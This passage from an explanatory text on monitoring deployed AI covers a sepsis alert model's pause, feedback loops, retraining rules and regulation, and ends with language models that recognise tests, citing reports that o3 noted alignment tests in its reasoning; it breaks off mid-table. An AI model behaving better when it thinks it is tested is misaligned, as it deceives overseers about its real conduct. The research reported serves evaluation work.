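From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of alerts rose by 43%. The nurses were right that there were more alerts, but these figures don't show whether the model had become less accurate.

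One explanation is that the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the patients who stayed away were mostly healthier than those who still came. This can explain only part of the change. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be 14%, not 21%, and removing patients can't increase the number of alerts. The extra alerts must have come from new patients or higher scores. Many of the new patients were very ill. Wong and colleagues note that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave went to intensive care or died, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct.

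The other explanation is that the shift made the model wrong. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues call the alerts spurious and argue that the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that would once have suggested a bacterial infection could now come from COVID-19.

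Both explanations involve a change in the patients, but they differ on whether a patient with a given score was still as likely to have sepsis as before. The number of alerts isn't enough to determine that. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and they say only that dataset shift "could have" caused the increase. Karandeep Singh, who headed the Michigan committee responsible for clinical AI, was an author of both papers, and the later paper's more cautious wording fits the evidence better. To decide between the explanations, the hospital could have drawn random samples of alerts from February and April and had clinicians judge from the records how many of the patients had sepsis.

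Either explanation could justify the pause. Nurses may not have had time to respond even to correct alerts. Wong and colleagues add that many hospitals designed their alert responses for bacterial sepsis, so those responses may not suit patients with COVID-19.

### Why nurses noticed extra alerts before missed cases

The model also performed poorly in an external validation at a large academic hospital, but this did not lead to the pause. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the validation found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. The validation used admissions from 2018 and 2019, so the pandemic did not cause the missed cases.

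Suppose that 70 out of 1,000 hospital stays involve sepsis. The model raises an alert for 23 of those patients, along with 157 false alerts. Each false alert interrupts a nurse, who can often see fairly soon that the patient seems well. The 47 missed patients are among the 820 who had no alert, or about one in 17. When a missed patient becomes ill, staff diagnose sepsis in the usual way, and nothing prompts them to look up what the model had predicted.

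A sudden change is also easier to notice than a constant problem. Michigan's nurses could compare April with March, but if a model has missed most cases since its first day, its users have no better period to compare it with.

Complaints are therefore much better at revealing shifts that increase the number of alerts than those that reduce it. If the pandemic had halved every score, the nurses would have had fewer interruptions and little reason to complain, while the model missed even more patients. A hospital that relies on complaints should at least investigate unexplained drops in the number of alerts as well.

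Epic released a second version of the model in November 2022. The first version used fixed coefficients, whereas the second learns from each hospital's own data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the first version found AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.83. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version across 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems.

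Training on local data reduces the mismatch with the hospital's patients, but it doesn't protect against later changes. The second version still had a low positive predictive value and a high alert burden. The study recommends silencing some alerts, which would reduce the burden on nurses but also weaken the signal that led Michigan to act.

### Who can stop the model

A nurse can ignore an alert, but she usually can't turn the model off for everyone. At Michigan, her complaint had to reach a committee with the power to turn it off. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of clinical AI, argues that human review is not enough if the reviewer can't reliably detect errors, has too little time to question the outputs, or receives too many of them. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends that a committee name the people accountable for each system before deployment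 and prepare a plan for withdrawing it.

The committee also needs a rule for when to stop, because a pause removes correct alerts along with false ones. If a correct alert has a benefit of $B$ and a false one has a cost of $C$, the alerts are worth having as long as

$$\text{PPV} > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

The minimum positive predictive value is 5% if one correct alert is worth the time that 19 false alerts take, and 20% if it is worth the time that only four take. False alerts are a greater burden when nurses are short of time, so a hospital could reasonably keep a model in February and pause it in April even if its positive predictive value had not changed.

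During a pause, a hospital can keep the model running without showing its predictions to clinicians. Finlayson and colleagues suggest doing this in a new setting before clinicians see a model's output. The committee can then compare the predictions with what happens to the patients, knowing that no alert has affected their treatment.

Regulators can act on a larger scale. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published 44 recommendations for AI in healthcare, according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*. The proposals include continuous monitoring after approval and the power to withdraw approval from products that stop working effectively. But a national regulator is unlikely to notice a problem in one hospital before the hospital's staff do.

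### The checklist of Finlayson and colleagues

The letter that discusses the Michigan case also contains a checklist of 14 questions about changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour. For each question, it gives separate tasks to frontline clinicians and to the governance committee. Five of the questions are:

| Question | Example | Frontline clinicians | Governance committee |
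|---|---|---|---|
| Are there new devices or tests? | A more sensitive troponin test changes what a detectable level means | Report changes in how staff collect data | Identify changes in devices and procedures |
| Is there new record software? | An update changes the definition of a variable | Report models that behave differently afterwards | Check the model's inputs before the change and monitor them afterwards |
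| Are there new treatments? | Statins make predictions of heart disease inaccurate | Report risks that are consistently too high or too low | Monitor accuracy and calibration |
| Has the name or definition of a disease changed? | Guidelines on sepsis disagree | Report the affected models | Measure performance again |
| Has the AI changed how people work? | Radiologists rely too much on software for reading mammograms | Watch for their own biases | Train users and monitor how far they rely on the model |

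The checklist uses staff knowledge that a statistical monitor lacks. A supplement by Finlayson and colleagues describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly got worse when the hospital changed its record software, because the new software recorded identical measurements differently. In another case, a melanoma classifier's specificity varied by up to 40%, depending on whether a surgeon had marked the skin with ink. Staff knew about the new software and could see the ink, so they only needed to know that these things affected the model.

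Other tasks on the checklist are much less realistic for clinicians. One is to report models that systematically predict too much or too little risk, but a nurse may need hundreds of cases with known outcomes to notice this. Another is to compare the predictions with their own judgement, which automation bias can distort. A hospital would do better to ask clinicians about events, such as a new test or form, and measure error rates through an audit. The checklist is expert advice, and the letter includes no test of whether hospitals that use it detect shifts sooner.

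The letter also asks committees to make reporting easy and to tell clinicians what happened to their reports. A nurse who never hears back will probably stop reporting.

### NIST AI 800-4

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is a report, not a standard, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It collects problems and open questions from 87 papers and three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It focuses on generative AI, though the authors consider the ideas relevant to other models.

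The report divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society. Drift detection falls under the first category and over-reliance under the third. If a hospital assigned these two to different teams, nobody might notice that users were following a model that had become less accurate.

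Participants said that they lacked trusted standards and often didn't know what to measure. One said there was no clear plan for what to do after a monitor found an anomaly. Rao and colleagues also describe how hard it is to expand human review as fast as organisations expand their use of AI. A random audit partly avoids this problem because the number of cases it needs depends on the size of the change to be detected and hardly at all on the number of predictions, so a sample of 253 is about as informative for a million predictions as for 10,000.

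The open questions that NIST (2026) lists in its announcement include how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human monitoring. NIST AI 800-4 does not give hospitals a number to use for their audits.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this advice into law for systems it classifies as high-risk. Providers, who develop these systems or put them on the market, must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its outputs and stop it. Providers must also collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime and report serious incidents to the authorities.

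Deployers, such as hospitals and banks, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think its use presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them, The National Law Review reported that month. They are now due to apply from December 2, 2027, for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include credit scoring and emergency patient triage, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

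The duty to suspend a system depends on someone noticing the risk. The Act requires monitoring but does not specify how many cases a deployer must check. A hospital that waited for complaints might therefore see no reason to suspend a model that was missing most of the cases it was meant to detect.

### Oversight in published deployments

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the 12 studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. In response, the researchers wrote a six-point checklist covering the stages from initial design to maintenance after deployment.

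Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live", which is stronger than the finding. A hospital may have oversight that a study doesn't mention, especially if the study was written soon after launch. Yesil's article also doesn't name the review or the 12 studies, so readers can't check how long each system had been in use or what the reviewers counted as a formal mechanism.

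## Outcome feedback and retraining

Reviewers judge only a sample of cases, but a hospital records outcomes for most of its patients during routine care. It can use these records to measure the model's performance and retrain it on recent cases. However, the records may arrive late, cover only some patients, or reflect what staff did in response to the model.

### From a prediction to an update

For a patient with an alert, the feedback loop has six steps:

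1. The model predicts that the patient will fall ill and raises an alert.
2. A nurse acts on the alert or ignores it.
3. The patient falls ill or stays well.
4. Someone records a diagnosis, which becomes the outcome label.
5. An analyst links the labels to the stored predictions and calculates the model's performance.
6. A committee decides whether to change the model.

Even with correct labels, the committee can misread the results. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In the median month of its first year, the model flagged 19 patients for each one it flagged correctly. In February 2021 this figure rose to 136. The centre had started using the model on a much broader group of patients, and among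 the original group the figure was 22. A committee that saw only the overall figure might have retrained the model even though its performance on the original group had barely changed.

The committee has several options, and the right one depends on the cause of the decline:

| Response | What changes | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the data | The inputs, but not the model | A laboratory has changed its units |
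| Recalibrate | The conversion of scores into risks | The ranking is still good, but the risks are too high or too extreme |
| Retrain | All of the model's weights | The relation between inputs and outcomes has changed |
| Revise | The choice of inputs or the type of model | A new test matters, but the model doesn't receive it |
| Withdraw | Clinicians no longer see predictions | No update restores acceptable performance |

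Recalibration replaces each patient's log-odds $s$ with $a + bs$. It estimates only $a$ and $b$, so it needs far fewer cases than retraining. Davis and colleagues warn that retraining on recent patients discards what the old model had learned, can overfit, and may do no better than recalibration. A hospital that buys its model may be unable to do either, because some licences forbid both.

Any of these updates can do harm if the outcomes are misleading. System A, one of the hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed, appeared to lose calibration. If successful treatment caused part of that apparent loss, recalibration would make the displayed risks too low for patients with high scores.

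### Late and missing outcomes

Late labels delay updates as well as detection. If diagnoses take up to eight weeks, as they did in one of Kopanitsa's systems, a model retrained today learns little from the past two months. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, point out that some shifts can't be corrected until enough data from the new conditions have accumulated.

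Other labels never arrive because a decision determines which outcomes anyone observes, a problem researchers call selective labels. Suppose a lender's model predicts default rates of 5% for one group of 600 applicants and 25% for another group of 400, so the lender rejects the 400. The economy then changes, and only 5% of the rejected group would now default. The lender is turning away 380 people who would have repaid, but its records show 30 defaults on 600 loans, as predicted.

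The opposite mistake, approving applicants who are too risky, is easy to find. If the default rate among the approved applicants rose to 25%, the lender would see 150 defaults instead of 30, and a retrained model would learn from them. Feedback therefore corrects the model when it is too generous but not when it is too strict. To check whether the model is too strict, the lender could approve 40 of the 400 rejected applicants at random. It would expect about ten defaults if the model is right and two if the risk has fallen to 5%. These defaults would lose the lender money and harm the borrowers.

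Hospitals have the same problem when patients go elsewhere. Davis, Walsh and Matheny also studied a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. They note that their records may miss readmissions to other hospitals. If more patients started going to a competitor, the model would appear to overestimate the risk.

Users' corrections can also disappear from the record. Suppose a retailer's model predicts sales of 100 loaves. The shop manager knows about a street festival, changes the order to 140, and sells 135. If the software keeps only the final order, an analyst will calculate an error of 5 loaves when the model's error was 35. As long as the manager keeps correcting the forecasts, the model can get much worse without the records showing it. If she had accepted the forecast, the shop would have sold all 100 loaves, and the forecast would have looked perfect. The retailer therefore needs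 to store the original forecast, the correction and the reason for it, and record when the bread sold out.

Some developers collect such information. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes Hyperscribe, a clinical AI agent whose developers use clinicians' feedback to find failures. They test each resulting change on a full benchmark before release. Clinicians have to report a problem before anyone can fix it, so this feedback has the same gaps as other complaints.

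### Treatment that makes correct alerts look false

In the original example, the alert model flags 800 of the 1,000 patients who will fall ill and raises 900 false alerts. Suppose that nurses respond to every alert and that treatment prevents illness in half of the 800. The records then show:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell ill | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Stayed well | 1,300 | 8,100 | 9,400 |
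| Total | 1,700 | 8,300 | 10,000 |

The measured sensitivity is 400 out of 600, or 67%, although the model identified 80% of the patients who would have fallen ill without treatment. The measured positive predictive value is 400 out of 1,700, or 24%, but it would have been 47% without treatment. Of the 1,300 alerts that look false, 400 were for patients whom the treatment kept from falling ill.

The better the treatment, the worse the model looks. If treatment prevents a share $q$ of the illnesses that the model correctly predicts, a true sensitivity of $s$ will appear as

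$$\frac{s(1-q)}{1-sq}$$

If a treatment prevented 90% of these illnesses, the model's measured sensitivity would be 29% and its positive predictive value 5%. A committee judging the model by these figures would probably withdraw it.

The table alone can't show whether the model has failed. It would look the same if treatment had no effect, only 600 patients were going to fall ill, and the model had a sensitivity of 67%. At Vanderbilt, the ratio of observed to predicted readmissions may have started to fall in the last year of the study. Davis and colleagues say this could mean either better care or worse calibration.

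Other effects can hide the problem by pushing the figures in the opposite direction. Suppose patients without an alert get fewer tests, so staff never diagnose 100 of the 200 the model missed. The measured sensitivity is then 400 out of 500, or 80%, which matches the true value only because two errors in the records cancel out.

Over-reliance can also inflate the figures. If clinicians wrongly diagnosed the illness in 30% of the 900 patients with false alerts, the records would show 270 false alerts as correct. A model retrained on those records would learn to flag similar patients more confidently.

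### Retraining on altered outcomes

Retraining turns a misleading measurement into a worse model. Suppose that the hospital raises an alert at a risk of 20% or more, that treatment halves the risk, and that each new version of the model learns only from records made under the previous one. The table follows three kinds of patient:

| Risk without treatment | Version 1 predicts | Then fall ill | Version 2 predicts | Then fall ill | Version 3 predicts |
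|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10%, no alert | 10% | 10%, no alert | 10% | 10%, no alert |
| 30% | 30%, alert | 15% | 15%, no alert | 30% | 30%, alert |
| 60% | 60%, alert | 30% | 30%, alert | 30% | 30%, alert |

Version 2 estimates a 15% risk for patients in the middle row, which is correct only if they get the treatment that version 1 triggered. It raises no alert, so nobody treats them early, and 300 of every 1,000 fall ill instead of 150. Version 3 restores the alerts, version 4 removes them again, and the cycle continues. Even if each version were trained on all past records, the estimate for these patients would hover around 20%, and their alerts would keep switching on and off.

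Patients in the bottom row always get an alert, but the meaning of their score has changed. It fell from 60% in version 1, which is their risk without treatment, to 30% in version 2, which is their risk with treatment. A nurse who reads 30% as the risk without treatment may give a very sick patient lower priority.

An ordinary test would not detect any of this, because each version's predictions match the records it was trained on and would look well calibrated on held-out cases from those records. The error appears only after the new version changes who gets treatment.

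### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict. In one of its examples, a bank charges a high interest rate to a customer it considers risky, which makes the customer more likely to default.

The theory replaces the fixed deployment distribution with a function. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using that model. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data that it brings about:

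$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Retraining finds the best model for the data that the previous model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

A model $\theta_{PS}$ is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

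A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. It can differ from a performatively stable model, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same equations can describe a bank with two equally large groups of very risky customers, $x = 1$ and $x = -1$. The model predicts a default probability of $0.5 + \theta x$, and the true probability is $0.5 + 0.2x + 0.2\theta x$. The last term is the effect of the prediction.

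Each round of retraining sets $\theta_{t+1} = 0.2 + 0.2\,\theta_t$. Starting from 0.2, this gives 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, and it settles at 0.25. The table shows the results for the riskier group, with the average squared error over both groups:

| Model | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect ($\theta = 0.20$) | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
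| Stable ($\theta = 0.25$) | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal ($\theta = 0.33$) | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated on the outcomes it produces. The optimal model isn't, but it has a lower error because its extreme predictions push the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes defaults easier to predict. It is "optimal" only in predictive accuracy, and more of the riskier customers default under it than under either of the other models.

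Retraining is guaranteed to reach a stable model only under certain conditions, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, sets out. The loss must curve upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$ around its minimum, its slope must change at a rate of at most $\beta$, and the data must shift by at most $\varepsilon$ for each unit of change in the model. Retraining then converges if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. The alert model violates the limit on how much the data can shift, because a patient's outcome depends on a threshold. A drop in the predicted risk from 20% to 19% removes the treatment and doubles the real risk.

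Even when retraining converges, it may produce a poor model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together under further conditions, but how close depends on how strongly the data react to the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the only stable model, which has the highest performative risk of any model.

The theory also assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution. In a hospital, new diseases and new laboratory equipment change the data, as do the hospital's own alerts, so a model that was stable last year may not be stable now.

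An alert model would be more useful if it predicted what happens without the system. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) distinguishes outcomes with the system in use from outcomes without it. Under its assumptions, a model that predicts the outcomes without the system stays the same after retraining, though it does not minimise the performative risk. That drawback seems acceptable, because a nurse deciding whom to treat needs to know the risk of doing nothing. But the hospital then has to find out what would have happened without the alerts.

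### Holdout groups and their cost

A holdout group is the most direct way to find out. The software picks some patients at random and stores their predictions without showing them to staff. These patients get the usual care, so the alerts can't have changed their outcomes.

Suppose that the hospital holds out 1,000 of its 10,000 patients. About 100 of them will fall ill, and the model will have identified 80. The measured sensitivity is therefore 80%, its true value. However, early treatment would have prevented 40 of those 80 illnesses. A smaller group harms fewer patients but gives a less precise answer:

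| Share of patients held out | Illnesses that alerts would have prevented | 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 58–92% |
| 10% | 40 | 71–87% |
| 50% | 200 | 76–83% |

A holdout group is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the alerts help. Withholding alerts is then part of an ordinary randomised trial, and patients in the group may be better off if the alerts lead to unnecessary treatment. Once the hospital knows that the alerts prevent half of these illnesses, withholding the alerts is much harder to justify.

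The hospital may not need a permanent held-out group. In the example, 47% of held-out patients with a hidden alert fall ill, compared with 24% of patients whose alert the nurses saw. The alerts about halve the risk, so the hospital can correct its other records by counting each recorded illness among flagged patients twice. It has to measure the effect again if the treatment or the nurses' response to the alerts changes. The hospital could also limit the group to patients with scores just above the threshold, whom a hidden alert would harm least, but this would show little about the effect on sicker patients.

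Pausing a model can provide similar data. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, describes an adaptive trial in which researchers stop using a model for any group of patients it seems to harm. Those patients return to standard care, and the researchers retrain the model on data collected during the pause. This is easier to justify ethically than withholding a tool that works. But the new data cover only those groups, so everyone else's records still reflect the model's alerts.

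### Retraining at seven Toronto hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested retraining on the records of 143,049 patients admitted to seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. To detect shifts without outcome labels, they applied maximum mean discrepancy to the model's output probabilities.

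The detector found a shift when a model from community hospitals was moved to academic ones, but not in the other direction. It found no shift for the pandemic period as a whole, but with a moving 14-day window it found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

Surprisingly, when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin blood test in 2015, the change caused no detectable shift, although it was the kind of announced change that Finlayson and colleagues tell committees to look out for. At another hospital, the detector responded to changes in how many BNP and D-dimer tests, which help diagnose heart failure and blood clots, staff ordered. The model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. A list of new equipment would not have included this change, because only the staff's ordering habits were different.

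The researchers then simulated retraining from March 2019 to August 2020. Retraining when the detector found a shift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best settings used the most recent 60 days of data, and training for too long made the model forget what it had learned earlier. Retraining on all patients also worked better than retraining only on those the model had flagged, so hospitals that follow up only patients with alerts may get worse results from retraining.

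According to the paper, retraining improved the AUROC during the pandemic by 0.44 compared with leaving the model unchanged. This figure is very unlikely to be right, because an AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance. The gains from training on data from several hospitals were only 0.04 to 0.05, so a misplaced decimal point seems likely. It is plausible that retraining helped, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

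The simulation also left out the hardest part of the problem, the model's effect on the outcomes used to retrain it. No clinician saw the predictions, so the model could not have affected who died. Subasri and colleagues list feedback loops among the risks of continual retraining.

### AEGIS: when to release a new version

A retrained model can be worse than the one it replaces, so someone has to decide whether to release it. In the United States, manufacturers generally can't change an authorised medical model without a new regulatory assessment. Under guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in August 2025, they can get a plan for future changes approved and then make those changes without a new submission.

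*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) turns such a plan into explicit rules. The software keeps a growing training set, a fixed "golden" test set that it never uses for training, and the latest batch of patients. After each retraining, the rules determine what happens to the new version. The table lists the main rules from a test on sepsis prediction, in the order the software applies them. The first version's sensitivity was 0.723.

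| Decision | Rule | Example from the test |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity on the golden set is below 0.65 | 0.428, after training on corrupted data |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity is below 0.66, or more than 0.015 below the first version's | 0.702 |
| Conditional approval, with closer monitoring | Drift score of the latest batch is between 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.412, with patients from another hospital |
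| Approve | The version passes all the checks | 0.753 |

A separate alarm covers the version already in use. It goes off if that version does badly on the latest batch or if the drift score exceeds 0.90. Either decision can come with or without an alarm. "Approve" with an alarm means the hospital has a better version ready to replace one that is at risk. "Reject" with an alarm is the most serious combination, because the current version may be unsafe and the hospital has no replacement ready.

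The separation is useful, but one result of the test is hard to defend. The software sent a version with a sensitivity of 0.702 to clinical review, then approved the next one, which had a sensitivity of 0.697. It skipped the comparison with the first version because an extreme batch of 100 patients had set off the alarm. Afdideh and colleagues argue that danger from the current version strengthens the case for replacing it, but a hospital rushing to replace a model has even more reason to have a clinician check the new one.

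The drift score also needs large batches. When Afdideh and colleagues compared real patients from two hospitals, the score exceeded 0.30 in 11% of batches of 200 patients and in all batches of 500, with no false alarms. It never exceeded 0.90, so the drift score alone would not have set off the alarm after a move to a different hospital.

Because the golden set is fixed, it can become outdated. In a second test, the model outlined brain tumours on scans, and the researchers scored its overlap with the correct outline from 0 to 1. The seventh retrained version scored 0.742 on the golden set, and the software rejected the next five because they scored lower. One of these scored 0.707 on the golden set but 0.931 on the latest batch. Rejecting it makes sense if the hospital still treats the kinds of patient in the golden set. If the hospital's patients have changed permanently, the rule protects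 performance on patients the hospital no longer sees. After a concept shift, such as a new definition of sepsis, the golden set's answers would also be out of date, and the rule could reject a version for correctly applying the new definition.

AEGIS does not solve the problem of altered outcomes either. It assumes that experts have given each case a reliable label, but an expert who sees that a treated patient stayed well may not know that the patient would have fallen ill without treatment. Afdideh and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept with illustrative thresholds, and have not tested it in live use.

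### Better models and worse decisions

A new version can be more accurate and still lead to worse decisions, because users have learned when to trust the old one. Suppose that a nurse uses a model for 1,000 patients, half of them over 65. The old version makes no errors on the younger patients and 100 on the older ones. She has learned to accept its predictions for the younger patients and to check the others, where she corrects three-quarters of the errors. An update then reduces the total number of errors but spreads them evenly:

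| | Model's errors, younger patients | Model's errors, older patients | Errors left after her checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0 | 100 | 25 |
| New version | 40 | 40 | 50 |

The model makes 20 fewer errors, but twice as many reach the patients, because she doesn't check the younger group.

Bansal et al. (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that updates which improve an AI's performance can make the person and the AI perform worse together. They call an update compatible if it fits what users have learned from the previous version. On three high-stakes classification tasks, standard training methods did not produce compatible updates. They propose penalizing the new model during retraining for errors on cases that the old version got right. A larger penalty makes the update more compatible but may make it less accurate.

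Compatibility with users' habits has a limit after a shift. If the old version has become unreliable for younger patients, no update can safely preserve the nurse's habit of trusting it for them, so she has to be told. Davis and colleagues report that the American College of Surgeons' surgical risk calculator displays a banner after an update to warn users that predictions may have changed. For the nurse, a banner announcing a more accurate model could make matters worse. She needs to know that the new version makes errors on younger patients.

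## Language models: unknown training data and user ratings as feedback

A hospital that pays for access to a general-purpose language model, which writes text in response to almost any kind of request, usually doesn't know what data the model was trained on or when it changed. The hospital would know both for an alert model it retrained itself, but the provider runs the language model on its own computers and can change it without asking the hospital.

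Many of the monitoring methods described so far, such as importance weighting, need cases from the training distribution $p_0$. Outsiders can't use them for a language model because they don't have its training data. Even the provider would find it hard to define $p_0$. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several stages of training. Developers start with a pre-trained model and train it further on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, which has no fixed set of correct answers. The model writes its own responses, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

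A hospital can use its own first months of requests as a reference instead. Comparing later requests with these shows whether requests have changed, but not whether they ever resembled the training data.

Tasks also differ between users. One doctor may ask for a summary of a patient's record and another for a letter to an insurer, so no single accuracy figure covers both. The answers are also free text, so evaluators have to decide what counts as an error before counting them. Two good summaries may not share a sentence, while one wrong digit in a dose can make an otherwise perfect summary dangerous.

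### New requests or a new model

Suppose doctors notice that the summaries have got worse. The hospital may have started using the tool for children with long, complicated records, which changes $p^*(x)$ but not the model $f$. Or the provider may have changed $f$, which isn't a distribution shift, though the doctors see the same bad summaries. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) lists both as forms of "model drift". The two causes need different responses, because the hospital can stop using the tool for children but only the provider can undo an update.

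The hospital can separate the effect of a changed model from the effect of changed requests if it has saved old requests and answers. Suppose reviewers accept 92% of the saved answers, 91% of the current model's answers to the same old requests, and 83% of its answers to new ones. The change in requests then accounts for eight of the nine percentage points lost.

*RADE* (2026), which proposes a framework for running language models safely, recommends testing every update on both a fixed set of requests and a fresh, shifted set. It measures the change between versions $t$ and $t+1$ as

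$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x}\,[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,]$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as answering, declining to answer or passing the request to a person. This measure misses an answer that gets worse without changing type. It can also be above zero when nothing has changed, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model answers a borderline request 90% of the time and declines it 10% of the time, two runs of the same version will differ 18% of the time. The hospital should therefore also measure how often the old version differs from itself.

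Providers' announcements only partly solve the problem. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) finds that providers give dates for replacing and retiring models. Google, for example, set October 8, 2026, as the date it would start sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. But providers don't give dates for changes in how they serve a model that keeps its name. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that a company's customers may therefore not receive the version described in its compliance documents.

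Without access to the model's internals, outsiders have to look for changes in its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) shows how easily they can miss one. In its tests, the change affected only some kinds of behaviour, so a single overall score would have hidden it. Most of the change also stopped showing when the model wrote a few hundred tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning before it answered. A hospital should therefore test the model with the same settings its doctors use.

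### Test items in the training data

The guarantee for held-out tests assumes that developers did not use the test cases to build the model. Developers of language models collect text so widely that it may include published test questions and their answers, a problem called contamination. If a model has memorised a share $c$ of the test and gets a share $a$ of the other questions right, its score is

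$$c + (1-c)\,a$$

With $c = 25\%$ and $a = 60\%$, the model scores 70%, but a user who asks new questions of the same difficulty will get right answers only 60% of the time. An outsider who doesn't know the training data doesn't know $c$, so they can't correct the score.

A test written after the model's training avoids contamination, but a lower score on it doesn't prove that the older test was contaminated. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh, 2022) describes researchers who rebuilt two well-known collections of test photographs by closely following the original procedures. Image classifiers lost between 3% and 15% of their accuracy on the new photographs. The loss apparently came from subtle differences between the old and new photographs, not from chance or tuning to the original test.

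### Models that recognise a test

Even a new test can mislead testers if the model can tell that it is a test and behaves differently. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. Suppose also that it misbehaves in 0.1% of the conversations it takes for tests and in 2% of the others. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 0.12%, while users will experience a rate of about 1.9%.

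In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported how often OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning that it seemed to be in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended. On alignment tests, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of training meant to make the model more capable, before any safety training, according to OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). On capability tests, it stayed at zero. These remarks also affected how often the finished model misbehaved.

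A model may detect a test even if its output doesn't mention one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. At each model's best layer, the classifier separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

Another approach is to ask the model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model did best. The comparison between models is imprecise because the scores for real conversations also depended on which model had written the replies. Li and colleagues measured what models can recognise when asked, which is probably more than they would recognise unprompted. They did not measure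 whether models act on what they recognise.

In June 2026, OpenAI published much starker figures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared ordinary tests of GPT-5.2 with real ChatGPT conversations. They also included replayed conversations, in which the model wrote a new reply to a real user's message:

| Share of transcripts | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Tests |
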